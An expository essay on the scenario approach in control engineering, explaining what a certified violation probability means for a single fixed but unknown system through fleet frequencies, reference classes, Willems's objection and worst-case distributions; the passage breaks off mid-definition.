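# What a scenario violation probability means for one fixed but unknown system

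## What a scenario certificate states and what it leaves open

The scenario approach is a method from control engineering for designing or checking a controller when some property of the controlled system is uncertain. A controller is a rule that turns measurements into commands, such as how far to open a valve at a given pressure. Whether the rule works may depend on the mass of a load, the friction in a joint or the gusts that strike a wing, which engineers rarely know exactly. So they use a computer to generate many random versions of the uncertain quantity, design or test the controller on those versions, and apply a theorem that bounds the probability of a failure on one further random version. A failure is any breach of the specification, the written requirement on the system's behaviour.

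The bound is easy to interpret when the controller will run on a new random version of the system each time, as when every flight brings a different gust. In many applications, however, it will run on a single machine whose mass and friction are fixed but unknown to the engineer. No new random version is drawn after that, so it is unclear what a violation probability of 1% means for that machine.

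Engineers accept a probability because a fully robust design, which meets the specification for every possible value of the uncertain quantity, is often too hard to compute. Such a design usually has to satisfy infinitely many constraints, and Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, note that these problems are computationally hard, and in many cases NP-hard. Their tutorial describes settling instead for robustness against a large majority of situations and choosing how large that majority should be. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, had already derived explicit sample sizes for testing a given control system on random parameters. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi extended the idea to design in the mid-2000s. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical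 Systems*, still list this approach among the main sources of guarantees for systems without a known model.

### From random draws to a certificate

The uncertain quantity $\theta$ may be a parameter, a disturbance or a starting state. The engineer chooses a probability distribution $P$, called the sampling distribution, over the values that $\theta$ might take. A computer then draws $N$ independent values from $P$, called scenarios. If the controller does not exist yet, an optimiser searches for the best one that meets the specification on all $N$ scenarios. If it already exists, the engineer simulates it on each scenario and counts the failures.

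Campi and colleagues work through a small design case. The output $y$ of a system responds to a command $u$ and to a measurable noise $w$:

$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t + b\,u_t + c_1 w_t + c_2 w_{t-1}.$$

The engineer must choose two gains, $k_1$ and $k_2$, in the rule $u_t = k_1 w_t + k_2 w_{t-1}$ to keep the variance of the output small. If the engineer knew $a$, $b$, $c_1$ and $c_2$, simple algebra would give gains that cancel the noise completely. In the example, these four parameters depend on two numbers, each between −1/3 and 1/3. Campi and colleagues drew 5,206 pairs uniformly from that square and used a solver to find the gains with the smallest worst-case variance over the resulting systems. The gains were $k_1 = -0.50$ and $k_2 = -0.53$, with a worst-case variance of 1.16. By the theorem, these gains keep the variance at or below 1.16 for all but at most 1% of the systems in the square,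 barring an unlucky set of draws whose probability is at most $10^{-10}$.

It matters what this is a fraction of. For a given controller, the violation set is the set of values of $\theta$ at which the controller breaks its specification. The violation probability $V$ is the probability that $P$ assigns to that set:

$$V = P\{\theta : \text{the controller breaks its specification at } \theta\}.$$

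Recent work such as *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses the same definitions. *Average and Worst-Case Techniques in Convex Optimization with Stochastic Uncertainty* (Calafiore and Dabbene, 2005) points out that when $P$ is uniform, $V$ is the volume of the "bad" parameters as a share of the whole. So the 1% in the compensator example is 1% of the area of a square. The definition of $V$ does not involve time, repetition or the actual machine.

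Computing $V$ exactly requires integrating over the whole parameter set, which is usually infeasible in many dimensions. The engineer therefore settles for an upper bound, the risk level $\varepsilon$. This bound can be loose. Calafiore and Dabbene solved a small data-fitting problem on 386 scenarios with $\varepsilon$ set to 10%, then estimated from a very large fresh sample that $V$ was about 0.5%.

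### Two probabilities over different things

A scenario certificate is the statement that $V \le \varepsilon$ with confidence at least $1-\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the probability, under $P$, that one further draw of $\theta$ lands in the violation set. The confidence parameter $\beta$ bounds the probability that the $N$ draws the computer has already made were unrepresentative enough to yield a false certificate. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) gives the two probabilities separate symbols for this reason. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, write $P^N$ for the distribution of the whole batch of draws.

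$\beta$ is needed because a controller designed on random scenarios is itself random, and so is its $V$. Campi and colleagues mention the extreme case in which all $N$ draws give the same scenario, so the sample contains almost no information about the others. Once the scenarios are drawn, the controller is fixed and $V$ is a fixed number that either exceeds $\varepsilon$ or does not. The figure $1-\beta$ describes how reliably the drawing procedure leads to true certificates.

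In practice $\beta$ gets little attention, because $N$ grows only with the logarithm of $1/\beta$ and an engineer can set $\beta$ to $10^{-10}$ or lower without adding many scenarios. Lowering $\varepsilon$ requires many more. For a design with ten variables and $\beta = 10^{-5}$, Campi and Garatti list 581 scenarios at $\varepsilon = 5\%$, 2,942 at 1% and 29,513 at 0.1%. Samari and colleagues compare $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ to "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard framework in machine learning theory, where "probably" corresponds to $1-\beta$ and "approximately" to $\varepsilon$.

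### How many draws a certificate needs

The simplest case is a controller that the engineer fixed before drawing any scenarios and that then passes on all of them. Suppose its true violation probability is worse than claimed, $V > \varepsilon$. A single draw misses the violation set with probability $1-V$, which is less than $1-\varepsilon$. The draws are independent, so all $N$ of them miss it with probability $(1-V)^N$, which is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. If the engineer picks $N$ large enough that

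$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta,$$

then a controller with $V > \varepsilon$ gets through the test with probability below $\beta$. Solving for $N$ gives

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\ln\bigl(1/(1-\varepsilon)\bigr)},$$

the sample size that also appears in *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025). For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.001$ the right-hand side is 6.908 divided by 0.01005, or 687.3, so 688 clean draws suffice. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for synthesising control policies, relies on a test with the same guarantee: if the search ends without a counterexample, the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$ with the stated confidence.

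A run with failures can still support a weaker certificate. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026), on motion planning for robots, uses as its bound the largest failure probability compatible with the observed number of failures at the chosen confidence. One failure among the 688 draws would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.3%. Estimating $V$ takes far more draws than bounding it after a clean run. Campi and Calafiore's formula for checking a finished design, in *Decision making in an uncertain environment*, requires 38,005 fresh draws to estimate $V$ to within one percentage point at $\beta = 0.001$.

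The derivation fails if the same draws were also used to choose the controller. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) shows the usual precaution for a neural network policy, which is to freeze the policy and then draw the test cases independently of training and model selection. If an engineer tests fifty candidates on the same 688 draws and keeps one that passes, each of the fifty had a chance of passing by luck. Adding up those chances lowers the guaranteed confidence from 99.9% to 95%.

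Design on the scenarios themselves needs a different theorem, and for convex problems there is one. A problem is convex, roughly, when any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable and the cost has no false minima. For a convex scenario program with $d$ decision variables, Campi and Garatti proved that the certificate holds whenever

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

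With $d = 1$, the sum has a single term, $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, and the condition is the same as for a fixed controller. With $d = 3$, the same $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.001$ require 1,119 draws, where a fixed controller needs 688. The extra draws are needed because the design is fitted to the sample. That fitting is limited, because at most $d$ of the scenarios determine the optimum, and removing any of the others would leave the solution unchanged. The compensator example has three variables, the two gains and the variance ceiling. Its 5,206 draws come from a simpler, more conservative formula, while the condition above requires about 2,900.

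Both bounds hold for every $P$, even an unknown one. Campi and Garatti illustrate this with 1,650 points drawn from an unknown density in the plane. With confidence $1-10^{-5}$, the narrowest strip that contains all the points also contains at least 99% of the probability mass. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) calls the bound "distribution-free", a standard term that is easy to over-read. It means that the required $N$ does not depend on $P$. The violation probability $V$ is the probability that $P$ assigns to the violation set, so the same controller on the same machine can have a different $V$ under a different $P$.

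### Variation and ignorance

Engineers divide the uncertainty that $P$ might describe into two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty comes from variation between repetitions or between members of a population. McFarland and Riha, in *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2*, give the example of material properties that differ among specimens in one lot. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about something fixed, and more information could reduce it. Their example is an average estimated from ten samples. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) attributes aleatory uncertainty to the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty to the observer.

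Scenario theory applies the same formulas to epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. In the compensator example, the unknowns are the system's parameters, and if there is only one such system, the uncertainty about them is epistemic. A page later in the same tutorial, Campi and colleagues design a controller for a system whose dynamics they know exactly. The scenarios there are random disturbance sequences, so the uncertainty is aleatory. That controller will face further draws of the disturbance, whereas the parameters of the single unknown system were drawn at most once and will not be drawn again.

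Whether uncertainty is labelled aleatory or epistemic can depend on what the modeller wants to do. For a manufacturer who ships ten thousand robot arms, joint friction varies from arm to arm, and the uncertainty is aleatory. For a customer who has installed one of those arms, the friction is a single unknown value that could be measured, and the uncertainty is epistemic. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) treat the label as a pragmatic choice, calling uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model. They add that a shared unknown can make seemingly separate failures dependent. Li and colleagues use wind loads on a building to show how the two kinds mix. The wind is random, but the statistics that describe it come from limited records and improve as the records grow. They also complain that many authors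 still fail to distinguish the two kinds in reliability calculations.

Analysts at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found input uncertainties harder to sort than in conventional risk assessment when they worked on a risk analysis whose underlying model was deterministic and had almost no inputs that varied at random. They report that some practitioners consider ambiguity in the sorting unimportant as long as it does not affect conclusions relevant to the decision. That seems a sensible test, but a scenario certificate can fail it badly, as a simple example shows.

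### A controller that fails in a narrow band

Let $\theta$ be a single number between 0 and 1, and suppose that a controller fails exactly when $\theta$ lies between 0.500 and 0.501. A narrow resonance might produce such a band. Nothing else is random, so at a given $\theta$ the system either always violates the specification or never does. The engineer doesn't know about the band, takes $P$ to be uniform on $[0, 1]$ and tests the controller on 688 draws. The violation set has width 0.001, so $V = 0.1\%$.

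All 688 draws miss the band with probability $0.999^{688}$, or about 0.50. So about half the time, the engineer sees no failures and issues the certificate that $V \le 1\%$ with confidence 99.9%. The certificate is true, since $V$ is actually 0.1%. But suppose the one real system's fixed and unknown parameter, $\theta^*$, is 0.5005. Then the system fails every time it is used. The engineer would issue the same certificate if $\theta^*$ were 0.6, in which case the system would never fail.

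No step of the procedure went wrong. The computer drew independently from the right distribution, the controller was fixed in advance, and the event whose probability $\beta$ bounds, a clean run when $V > \varepsilon$, did not occur. More draws would make the test more likely to detect this band, but it could still miss a narrower one. A certificate for $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ takes 6,905 clean draws, and about half of all tests of that size would miss a band one tenth as wide as this one.

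For a fixed $\theta^*$ with no other randomness, the constraint is either violated or not. The theorem bounds the probability that $P$ assigns to the violation set, but this bound does not determine whether $\theta^*$ is in that set. Campi and Calafiore compare decision makers who hold different distributions over the same set, and show when a bound under one distribution gives a bound under another. If a distribution $Q$ never gives any subset more than $\alpha$ times the probability that $P$ gives it, then a violation probability of at most $\varepsilon$ under $P$ is at most $\alpha\varepsilon$ under $Q$. The real system corresponds to the $Q$ that puts all its weight on $\theta^*$. A uniform $P$ gives that point probability zero, so no finite $\alpha$ exists and the bound does not carry over.

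Samari and colleagues consider it a limitation of the scenario approach that its guarantees are probabilistic even for deterministic systems. The probability comes from the sampling. Methods that test a regular grid of parameter values, and assume a bound on how fast the system's behaviour changes between neighbouring points, can give guarantees without any probability. In the example, a grid with spacing just under 0.001 would have hit the band after about a thousand tests. With ten parameters, the same spacing requires about $10^{30}$ tests, so engineers return to random sampling and to the question of how $P$ relates to $\theta^*$.

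### Four readings of the probability

On the frequency reading, $P$ describes how $\theta$ varies across many systems, and $V$ is the share of them that would fail. McFarland and Riha describe reliability in the same way, as a long-run proportion of the systems put into service. $P$ may instead be a weighting that the analyst chose to express what Campi and colleagues call the "relative importance" of different values, and $V$ is then the weighted share of the parameter set on which the controller fails. Someone who treats $P$ as a degree of belief about $\theta^*$ can read $V$ as how strongly they should expect this particular system to fail. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) treats $P$ this way, drawing scenarios from a distribution over one unknown system given its measured data. On the frequentist view, $\theta^*$ has no distribution and only the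 data are random, so any probability describes how a procedure performs over repeated samples. *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) attributes this kind of long-run guarantee to confidence regions.

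## The probability as a frequency among many systems

On the frequency reading, $V$ is the failure rate of one controller across many systems. Mass production roughly fits this reading. *Randomized Methods for Control of Uncertain Systems* (Dabbene and Tempo, 2015) lists hard disk drives and driver assistance, both of which are mass-produced, among the applications of randomised design. Suppose every drive of one model runs the same control software, but arm stiffness and bearing friction vary slightly from drive to drive.

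If the maker ships 10,000 drives and $V$ is 1%, about 100 of them will break the specification. If the drives vary independently, the count will usually lie between 80 and 120. The maker can budget for 100 replacements without knowing which drives will fail. A customer who buys ten drives has about a 90% chance of getting no bad ones, so ten drives are too few to estimate the rate.

The scenarios can also be real drives that the maker pulls at random from the production line and runs on a test bench. If 688 drives are tested and all of them pass, $V \le 1\%$ with confidence 99.9%. A distribution-free bound is most useful here, because nobody has to write down $P$, which is whatever variation the line produces. The bound still depends on the line staying as it was when the maker took the sample. It also requires independent draws, and drives that share a fault, such as bearings from a bad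 lot, are not independent. If an engineer simulates the scenarios instead, $V$ is the failure rate of the fleet only to the extent that the simulated spread matches the real one.

### A new environment every day

A single machine can also encounter a population of environments if its surroundings change between uses. Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, consider a drone that must carry a payload across a valley in weather that varies from day to day.

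Their model builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard description of step-by-step decisions. At each step, the system is in one of finitely many states, a strategy determines the action, and the next state is random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. In a parametric MDP, these probabilities are formulas with unknown quantities, such as the chance that the wind pushes the drone one cell off course. An uncertain parametric MDP adds a probability distribution $P$ over those quantities.

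For the drone, one draw from $P$ fixes a whole day. It sets how the weather affects flight in each zone of the valley and how the weather tends to change during the day. Individual gusts remain random, but their probabilities hold until the next day's draw. The specification is that the drone reaches its target safely with probability at least 90%. Given the day's parameters, either some strategy achieves this or none does. Let $I(\theta)$ be 1 if one does and 0 otherwise. The satisfaction probability is then

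$$F = \int I(\theta)\, dP(\theta) = 1 - V,$$

or in plain words the long-run share of days on which the mission is feasible.

Badings and colleagues also give an example small enough to check by hand. The system has one parameter, uniform on $[0,1]$, and meets its specification when the parameter lies between 0.13 and 0.525 or between 0.89 and 1. These intervals have lengths 0.395 and 0.11, so $F = 0.505$ and $V = 0.495$.

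The drone model has 900 parameters and about 10,000 states, so computing the integral directly is out of the question. Instead, Badings and colleagues draw $N$ days, solve the ordinary MDP for each and count the number $k$ on which no strategy is good enough. With confidence $1-\beta$, the satisfaction probability is at least the value $t$ that solves

$$\frac{\beta}{N} = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i} (1-t)^i\, t^{N-i}.$$

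The right-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer bad days if the true share of good days were $t$. With 20 bad days out of 100, the method gives a lower bound on the share of good days of 65.4% at 90% confidence and 62.2% at 99%. The formula does not depend on the number of states or parameters. Running the same calculation on the bad days gives a lower bound on $V$.

The benchmark used 5,000 randomly drawn days. When all weather conditions were equally likely, the mission was feasible on at least 90.6% of days and infeasible on at least 5.4%, each with confidence 99.99%, so $V$ lies between 5.4% and 9.4%. For the same drone in the same valley, the range rose to between 16.8% and 23.0% when wind towards the north was twice as likely as wind in other directions.

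An operator can read a rate of 90.6% directly as an average of at least 330 flying days a year. That average holds even if bad days come in spells, although a single year could then be much worse. But the three weather distributions in the benchmark are assumptions. To promise 330 days in a real valley, the operator would need weather records from that valley and would have to trust that the coming years will resemble them.

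### When the controller cannot see the parameters

In the drone benchmark, the planner observes the day's weather and computes a strategy for it. $V$ is therefore the share of days on which no strategy would have worked, not the failure rate of any one fixed controller. Badings and colleagues acknowledge this. The difference matters to a maker who must choose one controller in advance.

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, measured the difference on a drone benchmark of the same kind. They drew 200 sets of weather parameters, each representing one day, and set $\beta$ to $10^{-5}$. With a strategy tailored to each day's weather, the drone had at least a 30.1% chance of success on every sampled day. The theorem bounds the share of days with a lower chance at 5.6%, which is $1-\beta^{1/N}$, the formula for a fixed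 controller that passes every test. On new draws, with the strategy still tailored to the known weather, the observed share was 0.3%. When they computed the strategy for one day's weather and used it in another's, the chance of success fell below 30.1% on 74.9% of days.

The theorem still held, because it guaranteed only that a suitable strategy would exist. Rickard and colleagues then learned a single policy that needs no knowledge of the weather. This matters for deployment, but the policy did worse than the tailored strategies in every other respect. Its floor was 19.5%, its bound on the share of days below the floor was 24.5%, and the observed share was between 7% and 9%. The bound is looser because several of the sampled days shaped the policy. Learning the policy took almost 24 hours, against 16 minutes for the tailored strategies. However, the 24.5% bounds the failure rate of one controller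 across many environments, which is the quantity the population reading requires.

### From the fleet to one unit

The buyer of a single drive wants to know whether that drive is bad. Philosophers use the term *direct inference* for going from a frequency in a population to a degree of belief about one member. If 1% of the drives in a fleet are bad, and all the buyer knows about their drive is that it came from that fleet, they should be 1% confident that it is bad.

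The condition "all that someone knows" matters because the drive has to be a typical member of the fleet as far as the buyer can tell. The easiest way to ensure this is to have a clerk pick a drive at random from the warehouse. The chance of picking a bad one is then $V$, which is a fact about the random draw. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* gives a guarantee of this form, for a "randomly chosen uncertain plant model" (in control engineering, the "plant" is the system under control). Once the clerk has handed over the drive, it is either good or bad. The 1% now describes the buyer's information, and it remains reasonable only while the buyer knows nothing that sets this drive apart.

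A particular drive may not be a random draw from the fleet. Another customer may have returned it, it may run hot, or its owner may have installed it in a place unlike any in the tests. The buyer may also have chosen it because it was cheap, and it may have been cheap because something was wrong with it. None of this changes $V$, and the certificate remains true for the fleet, but it no longer justifies a conclusion about this drive.

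### Which fleet?

A buyer who knows nothing unusual about the drive still knows several ordinary facts about it, and each fact places it in a different population. This is the reference class problem. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) define it as arising when an individual belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the property in question has a different frequency in each.

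They illustrate it with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten were Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and 3 were Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if he counts as a spectator, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian. (Taken literally, these numbers give the answer away. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, only ten people paid, and Alfred is the only person who could have been counted twice, so he paid. With eleven payers the puzzle works as intended.)

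The same thing can happen with drives. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 drives are bad, including 60 of the 1,000 with a motor from one particular supplier and 4 of the 2,000 installed in cold rooms. A drive with that motor in a cold room then has a failure rate of 1%, 6% or 0.2%, depending on whether we group it with the whole fleet, the drives with that motor or the drives in cold rooms. If only 40 drives have both features, these counts allow anywhere from zero to four of them to be bad, a rate of 0 to 10%. The certificate that $V \le 1\%$ is correct for the whole fleet, but it doesn't help us choose among these rates.

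Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Where two classes overlap and nobody has data on the overlap, he advised collecting some. This is sensible, but it is awkward for a system with a fixed parameter, because the probability can change each time the parameter is measured more precisely. The earlier controller fails only in the narrow band from 0.500 to 0.501, so in a fleet whose parameters are uniform between 0 and 1, one unit in a thousand is bad. Suppose the owner of a unit with $\theta^* = 0.5005$ measures it with a crude gauge and finds that the value is between 0.498 and 0.508. Among units in that range, one in ten is bad. A better gauge narrows the range to between 0.5001 and 0.5009, where every unit is bad. The owner's figure has gone from 0.1% to 10% to 100%, and each was the correct frequency for its class.

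When only $\theta$ varies, the narrowest class contains only units with exactly the same parameter, and its failure rate is 0 or 1. Any rate in between comes from grouping the unit with others that have different parameters. A figure such as 0.1% is still the best estimate available to an owner without a gauge, but it depends on the owner's limited information and is not a failure rate of the machine itself.

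In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) divides the problem into a metaphysical part and an epistemological part. He dissolves the metaphysical part by treating probability as conditional from the start, so an event has no probability apart from some condition. Engineers who work with scenarios should find this easy to accept, because $V$ has always been a probability under a stated $P$. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains. The owner of the drive must still choose which of several correct conditional probabilities should guide the decision to switch it on.

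Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes predictions about many individuals at once, as the maker does. Suppose one model predicts failures from the motor supplier and another from the climate, and each matches the records for the classes it was built on. If they disagree about a large number of drives, those drives form a class of their own. The maker can measure the failure rate of that class, find that at least one model is wrong, correct it, and compare the two again. Two models that both keep matching the measured rates cannot disagree much about many drives. They can still disagree about one drive, because the maker can learn very little about a rate from a single drive's failure.

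The frequency reading is strongest for those responsible for the whole fleet, such as a manufacturer, an insurer or a regulator. The owner of one unit can use the fleet's frequency only if nothing known about the unit suggests it belongs to a different class.

### Willems's objection

In 2010 Marco Campi defended randomised methods in *Why is resorting to fate wise?*, and the control theorist Jan Willems replied in *Probability in Control?*. According to Willems, Campi used the word "Bayesian" for how often a system occurs compared with other systems. Willems objects that "Bayesian" always refers to degrees of belief, and that Campi is describing a relative frequency. In the situation Campi describes, the designer must know exactly how often each plant occurs, yet be unable to measure the parameters of the plant at hand. Willems writes that he "struggled to imagine a convincing engineering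 example" of this. He suspects that probability is serving as a cure-all for uncertainty, used to turn the problem into mathematics without going back to the physics.

The sealed product is such an example, or close to one. A maker of drives can measure several hundred of them on a bench and learn much about how they vary. Measuring every drive and tuning its controller to match would take time on the production line, and the maker may judge that this costs more than replacing the failures. Willems was looking for a case where measurement is impossible, whereas here the obstacle is cost. The designer doesn't need to know the frequencies exactly, because independent draws are enough, and the maker can get those by measuring drives on the bench. The single policy that Rickard and colleagues trained also fits Willems's description, because their designer can sample many environments but the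 drone does not measure the one it is flying through.

A milder form of his objection still holds. Where calibrating each unit is cheap, the maker should do it, which makes a certificate for an uncalibrated fleet unnecessary. The population reading then applies only to the variation that calibration misses, such as wear and temperature.

Willems makes a related objection that is harder to answer by appealing to a fleet. He takes Campi to imply that a design known to be stable with probability 0.1 is better than one that is not robustly stable and has no stated probability of stability. Willems doubts this, because robust stability means stability for every value of the parameters. For a fleet, the probability is at least informative, but it means that nine units in ten will be unstable, which is a reason to scrap the design.

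The objection has no good reply when the plant exists only once, as with a chemical reactor built to order. Willems's example of an obvious relative frequency is the price of the cars sold in a country last year, where an official can look up the sales. There are no such records for reactors that might have been built with other reaction rates. An engineer who draws scenarios for this reactor from a uniform distribution has not counted any reactors, so the result is a frequency only among plants that the engineer has made up.

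Campi does not seem to rely on such a population either. In *Randomization in Systems and Control*, his slides for a talk on the same theme, he contrasts an artificial distribution $P$ that "exists in the algorithm" with a Bayesian distribution $Q$ that is supposed to describe reality, and he writes "poor modeling" beside $Q$. Yet he also describes the compensator design there as keeping the output variance below 1.16 "for all plants but a small fraction (1%)". Those plants are only points in the square of parameter values, but a reader could easily take them for machines in service.

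## The probability as a weighting chosen by the analyst

$P$ can express only the relative importance of different situations. Campi and colleagues allow this reading, as does *Modulating Robustness in Control Design* (Garatti and Campi, 2013). A certificate that $V \le 1\%$ then means that the failures carry at most 1% of the total weight. This reading doesn't require $\theta^*$ to have been produced by chance, or $P$ to be a basis for betting on where it lies. So even if the plants in the compensator design are only points in a square, the 1% can be worth controlling, provided someone can explain how the points are weighted.

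This reading applies only when the engineer chooses $P$. *The scenario approach* (Campi, Carè and Garatti, 2021) treats scenarios mainly as observed data, such as records of the weather around a building or of patients who received a therapy. The population then fixes $P$, and no one assigns weights. For the reactor built to order, the engineer has to specify $P$ and justify the choice.

For the same controller and the same parameter set, $V = 0$ if the analyst gives the violation set no weight and $V = 1$ if the analyst puts all the weight there. Bai, Tempo and Fu conclude in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* that $V$ is meaningless without some argument for the distribution.

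Using the uniform distribution by default is also a choice, and one that few designers would make on purpose in the compensator example. The parameter $a$ is 0.45 for the nominal system, which is at the centre of the square. But the formula that Campi and colleagues use for $a$ is so steep there that $a$ rises to about 0.93 only 0.02 away from the centre. A disc of that radius covers less than 0.3% of the square. Uniform weighting therefore gives systems that resemble the nominal one less than 0.3% of the total weight, and a compensator could fail on all of them and still satisfy a 1% certificate. The published gains do well at the centre, with an output variance of about 0.12, but the certificate did not require this.

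### Looking for the most pessimistic distribution

An analyst can justify a convention by showing that it errs on the side of caution. In *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, Lagoa and Barmish (2002) consider an engineer who knows the limits of each parameter but nothing about its distribution. One of their examples is a mass on a spring whose stiffness lies between 0.2 and 0.8. At low frequency, the average displacement per unit of force is 2.31 if the stiffness is uniform over that range, but 2.00 if precise manufacturing keeps it close to 0.5. Knowing only the limits, the engineer has no reason to prefer either figure. Lagoa and Barmish suggest specifying a class of plausible distributions and reporting the worst result among them.

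The class comes from *The uniform distribution* (Barmish and Lagoa, 1997). Each parameter has a nominal value and a known maximum deviation. A distribution belongs to the class if the parameters are independent, deviations up and down are equally likely, and larger deviations are never more likely than smaller ones. The survey's example is a capacitor with a nominal value of 50 microfarads and an actual value anywhere between 30 and 70. The flattest distribution in the class is uniform over the whole range. At the other extreme, the survey includes a spike at the nominal value.

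There are infinitely many distributions in between, but the search for the worst one is manageable because of a result that Lagoa and Barmish call the Truncation Principle. Take any density on $[-r, r]$ that is symmetric and never increases away from zero, and cut the area under its curve into thin horizontal layers. Each layer is a uniform density on some shorter interval $[-t, t]$. The original density is therefore a mixture of such uniform densities, and the probability of meeting the specification is a weighted average of the probabilities under them. An average cannot be smaller than its smallest term. With several independent parameters, the argument works for one parameter at a time, so

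$$\inf_{f \in \mathcal F} P_f(\text{specification met}) = \inf_{0 \le t_i \le r_i} P_{u_t}(\text{specification met}),$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the class and $u_t$ is uniform on the box with half-widths $t_1, t_2, \dots$ around the nominal values. Instead of searching over all densities, the engineer only has to search over one number per parameter.

Sometimes even that search is unnecessary. Suppose a single parameter meets the specification exactly when its deviation is between $-a$ and $a$. Under a uniform distribution on $[-t, t]$ with $t > a$, the share of good values is $a/t$, which falls as $t$ grows, so the uniform distribution over the full range is the worst case. Barmish and Lagoa proved a version for many parameters, which holds when the set of good values is convex and symmetric about the nominal point. Then an engineer who draws scenarios uniformly and certifies $V \le \varepsilon$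 has certified it for every distribution in the class. Lagoa and Barmish see this as a solid rationale for the folk rule of using the uniform distribution when in doubt. The result also holds if, whenever a point is good, the whole box between that point and the nominal one is good too.

The uniform distribution can be far from the worst case if the good set does not have one of these shapes. The survey's example is an amplifier whose output voltage must not exceed 96.3 volts after a step in the input. Two of its capacitances are uncertain, one between 0.755 and 1.695 microfarads and the other between 0.75 and 4.55. Sampling uniformly over both ranges, Lagoa and Barmish estimate that the amplifier meets the specification with probability 0.691. Under the worst distribution in the class, the probability is 0.486. That distribution keeps the first capacitance within 0.17 microfarads of its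 midpoint and the second within 0.275. So $V$ is 31% under the distribution that looks most cautious and 51% under a much tighter one. A factory that tightened its tolerances this way would produce more faulty amplifiers, because failing combinations are relatively common near the middle of the ranges.

The controller that fails when $\theta$ is between 0.500 and 0.501 is a more extreme case. If the nominal value of $\theta$ is 0.5, the class includes both the uniform distribution on $[0, 1]$ and the uniform distribution between 0.499 and 0.501. $V$ is 0.1% under the first and 50% under the second.

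Lagoa and Barmish give an example where the conditions do hold. The stability of their system depends on the roots of a polynomial of degree 14, and twelve of its coefficients are uncertain, each by up to $r$ in either direction. By Kharitonov's theorem, all the possible polynomials are stable if four particular ones are, and this check guarantees stability for $r$ below 0.021. Lagoa and Barmish then set $r$ to 0.03, about 40% beyond this limit, and found that 99,951 of 100,000 uniform draws were stable.

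That figure applies only to the uniform distribution. To cover the whole class, Lagoa and Barmish applied Kharitonov's theorem to the box between the nominal point and each draw, and counted the draw as a success only if the entire box was stable. This gave an estimated lower bound of 0.99936 for every distribution in the class. The box that the classical limit guarantees makes up $0.7^{12}$, or 1.4%, of the volume of the larger box. An engineer who insists on a full guarantee therefore gives up nearly 99% of the larger box to exclude well under 0.1% of it.

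### Why this argument needs a production line

The class describes how manufactured parts scatter around a target. An inspector could measure a crate of capacitors to find out whether small deviations are more common than large ones and whether deviations are equally common in both directions. A single plant with fixed coefficients has no scatter. Its "distribution" is a spike at $\theta^*$, which belongs to the class only if $\theta^*$ equals the nominal value. If the twelve coefficients of its polynomial lie in the unstable part of the box, the plant is unstable regardless of the bound of 0.99936.

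The assumptions can fail in a factory too. An oven that runs hot may shift every component in a batch in the same direction, so the deviations are not independent. A supplier who picks out the most accurate capacitors to sell at a higher price leaves behind a batch with few values near the target. Lagoa and Barmish drop independence for what control engineers call unstructured uncertainty, where the errors do not belong to separate physical components, and use a class in which only the overall size of the deviation matters. One could also treat the class as a set of reasonable opinions about $\theta^*$, but then $P$ is a degree of belief and no longer a weighting.

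Bai and colleagues look for a justification that does not restrict the class in this way. They prove that, in a certain minimax sense, the worst-case distribution is the one the analyst used to define volume. For example, if volume is ordinary volume, the worst case is the uniform distribution. They concede that this result is unsurprising. It gives little help in deciding how to measure volume, so the choice of ordinary volume still needs a defense.

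Bai and colleagues' other result is more useful for a single system. Suppose an engineer wants to find the largest value of a function by random search and knows only a limit on the function's slope. They prove that the uniform distribution needs no more draws than any other distribution they consider. A non-uniform density leaves some region thinly sampled, and the peak could be there. This argument is about where to sample, so it applies equally if $\theta$ never varies.

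### From a small volume to every parameter value

A limit on the slope also makes it possible to turn a statement about volume into a statement about the real machine. Let $f(\theta)$ measure how badly the controller breaks its specification at $\theta$, with $f(\theta) \le 0$ when the specification is met. Suppose that $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that

$$|f(\theta) - f(\theta')| \le L\,|\theta - \theta'|$$

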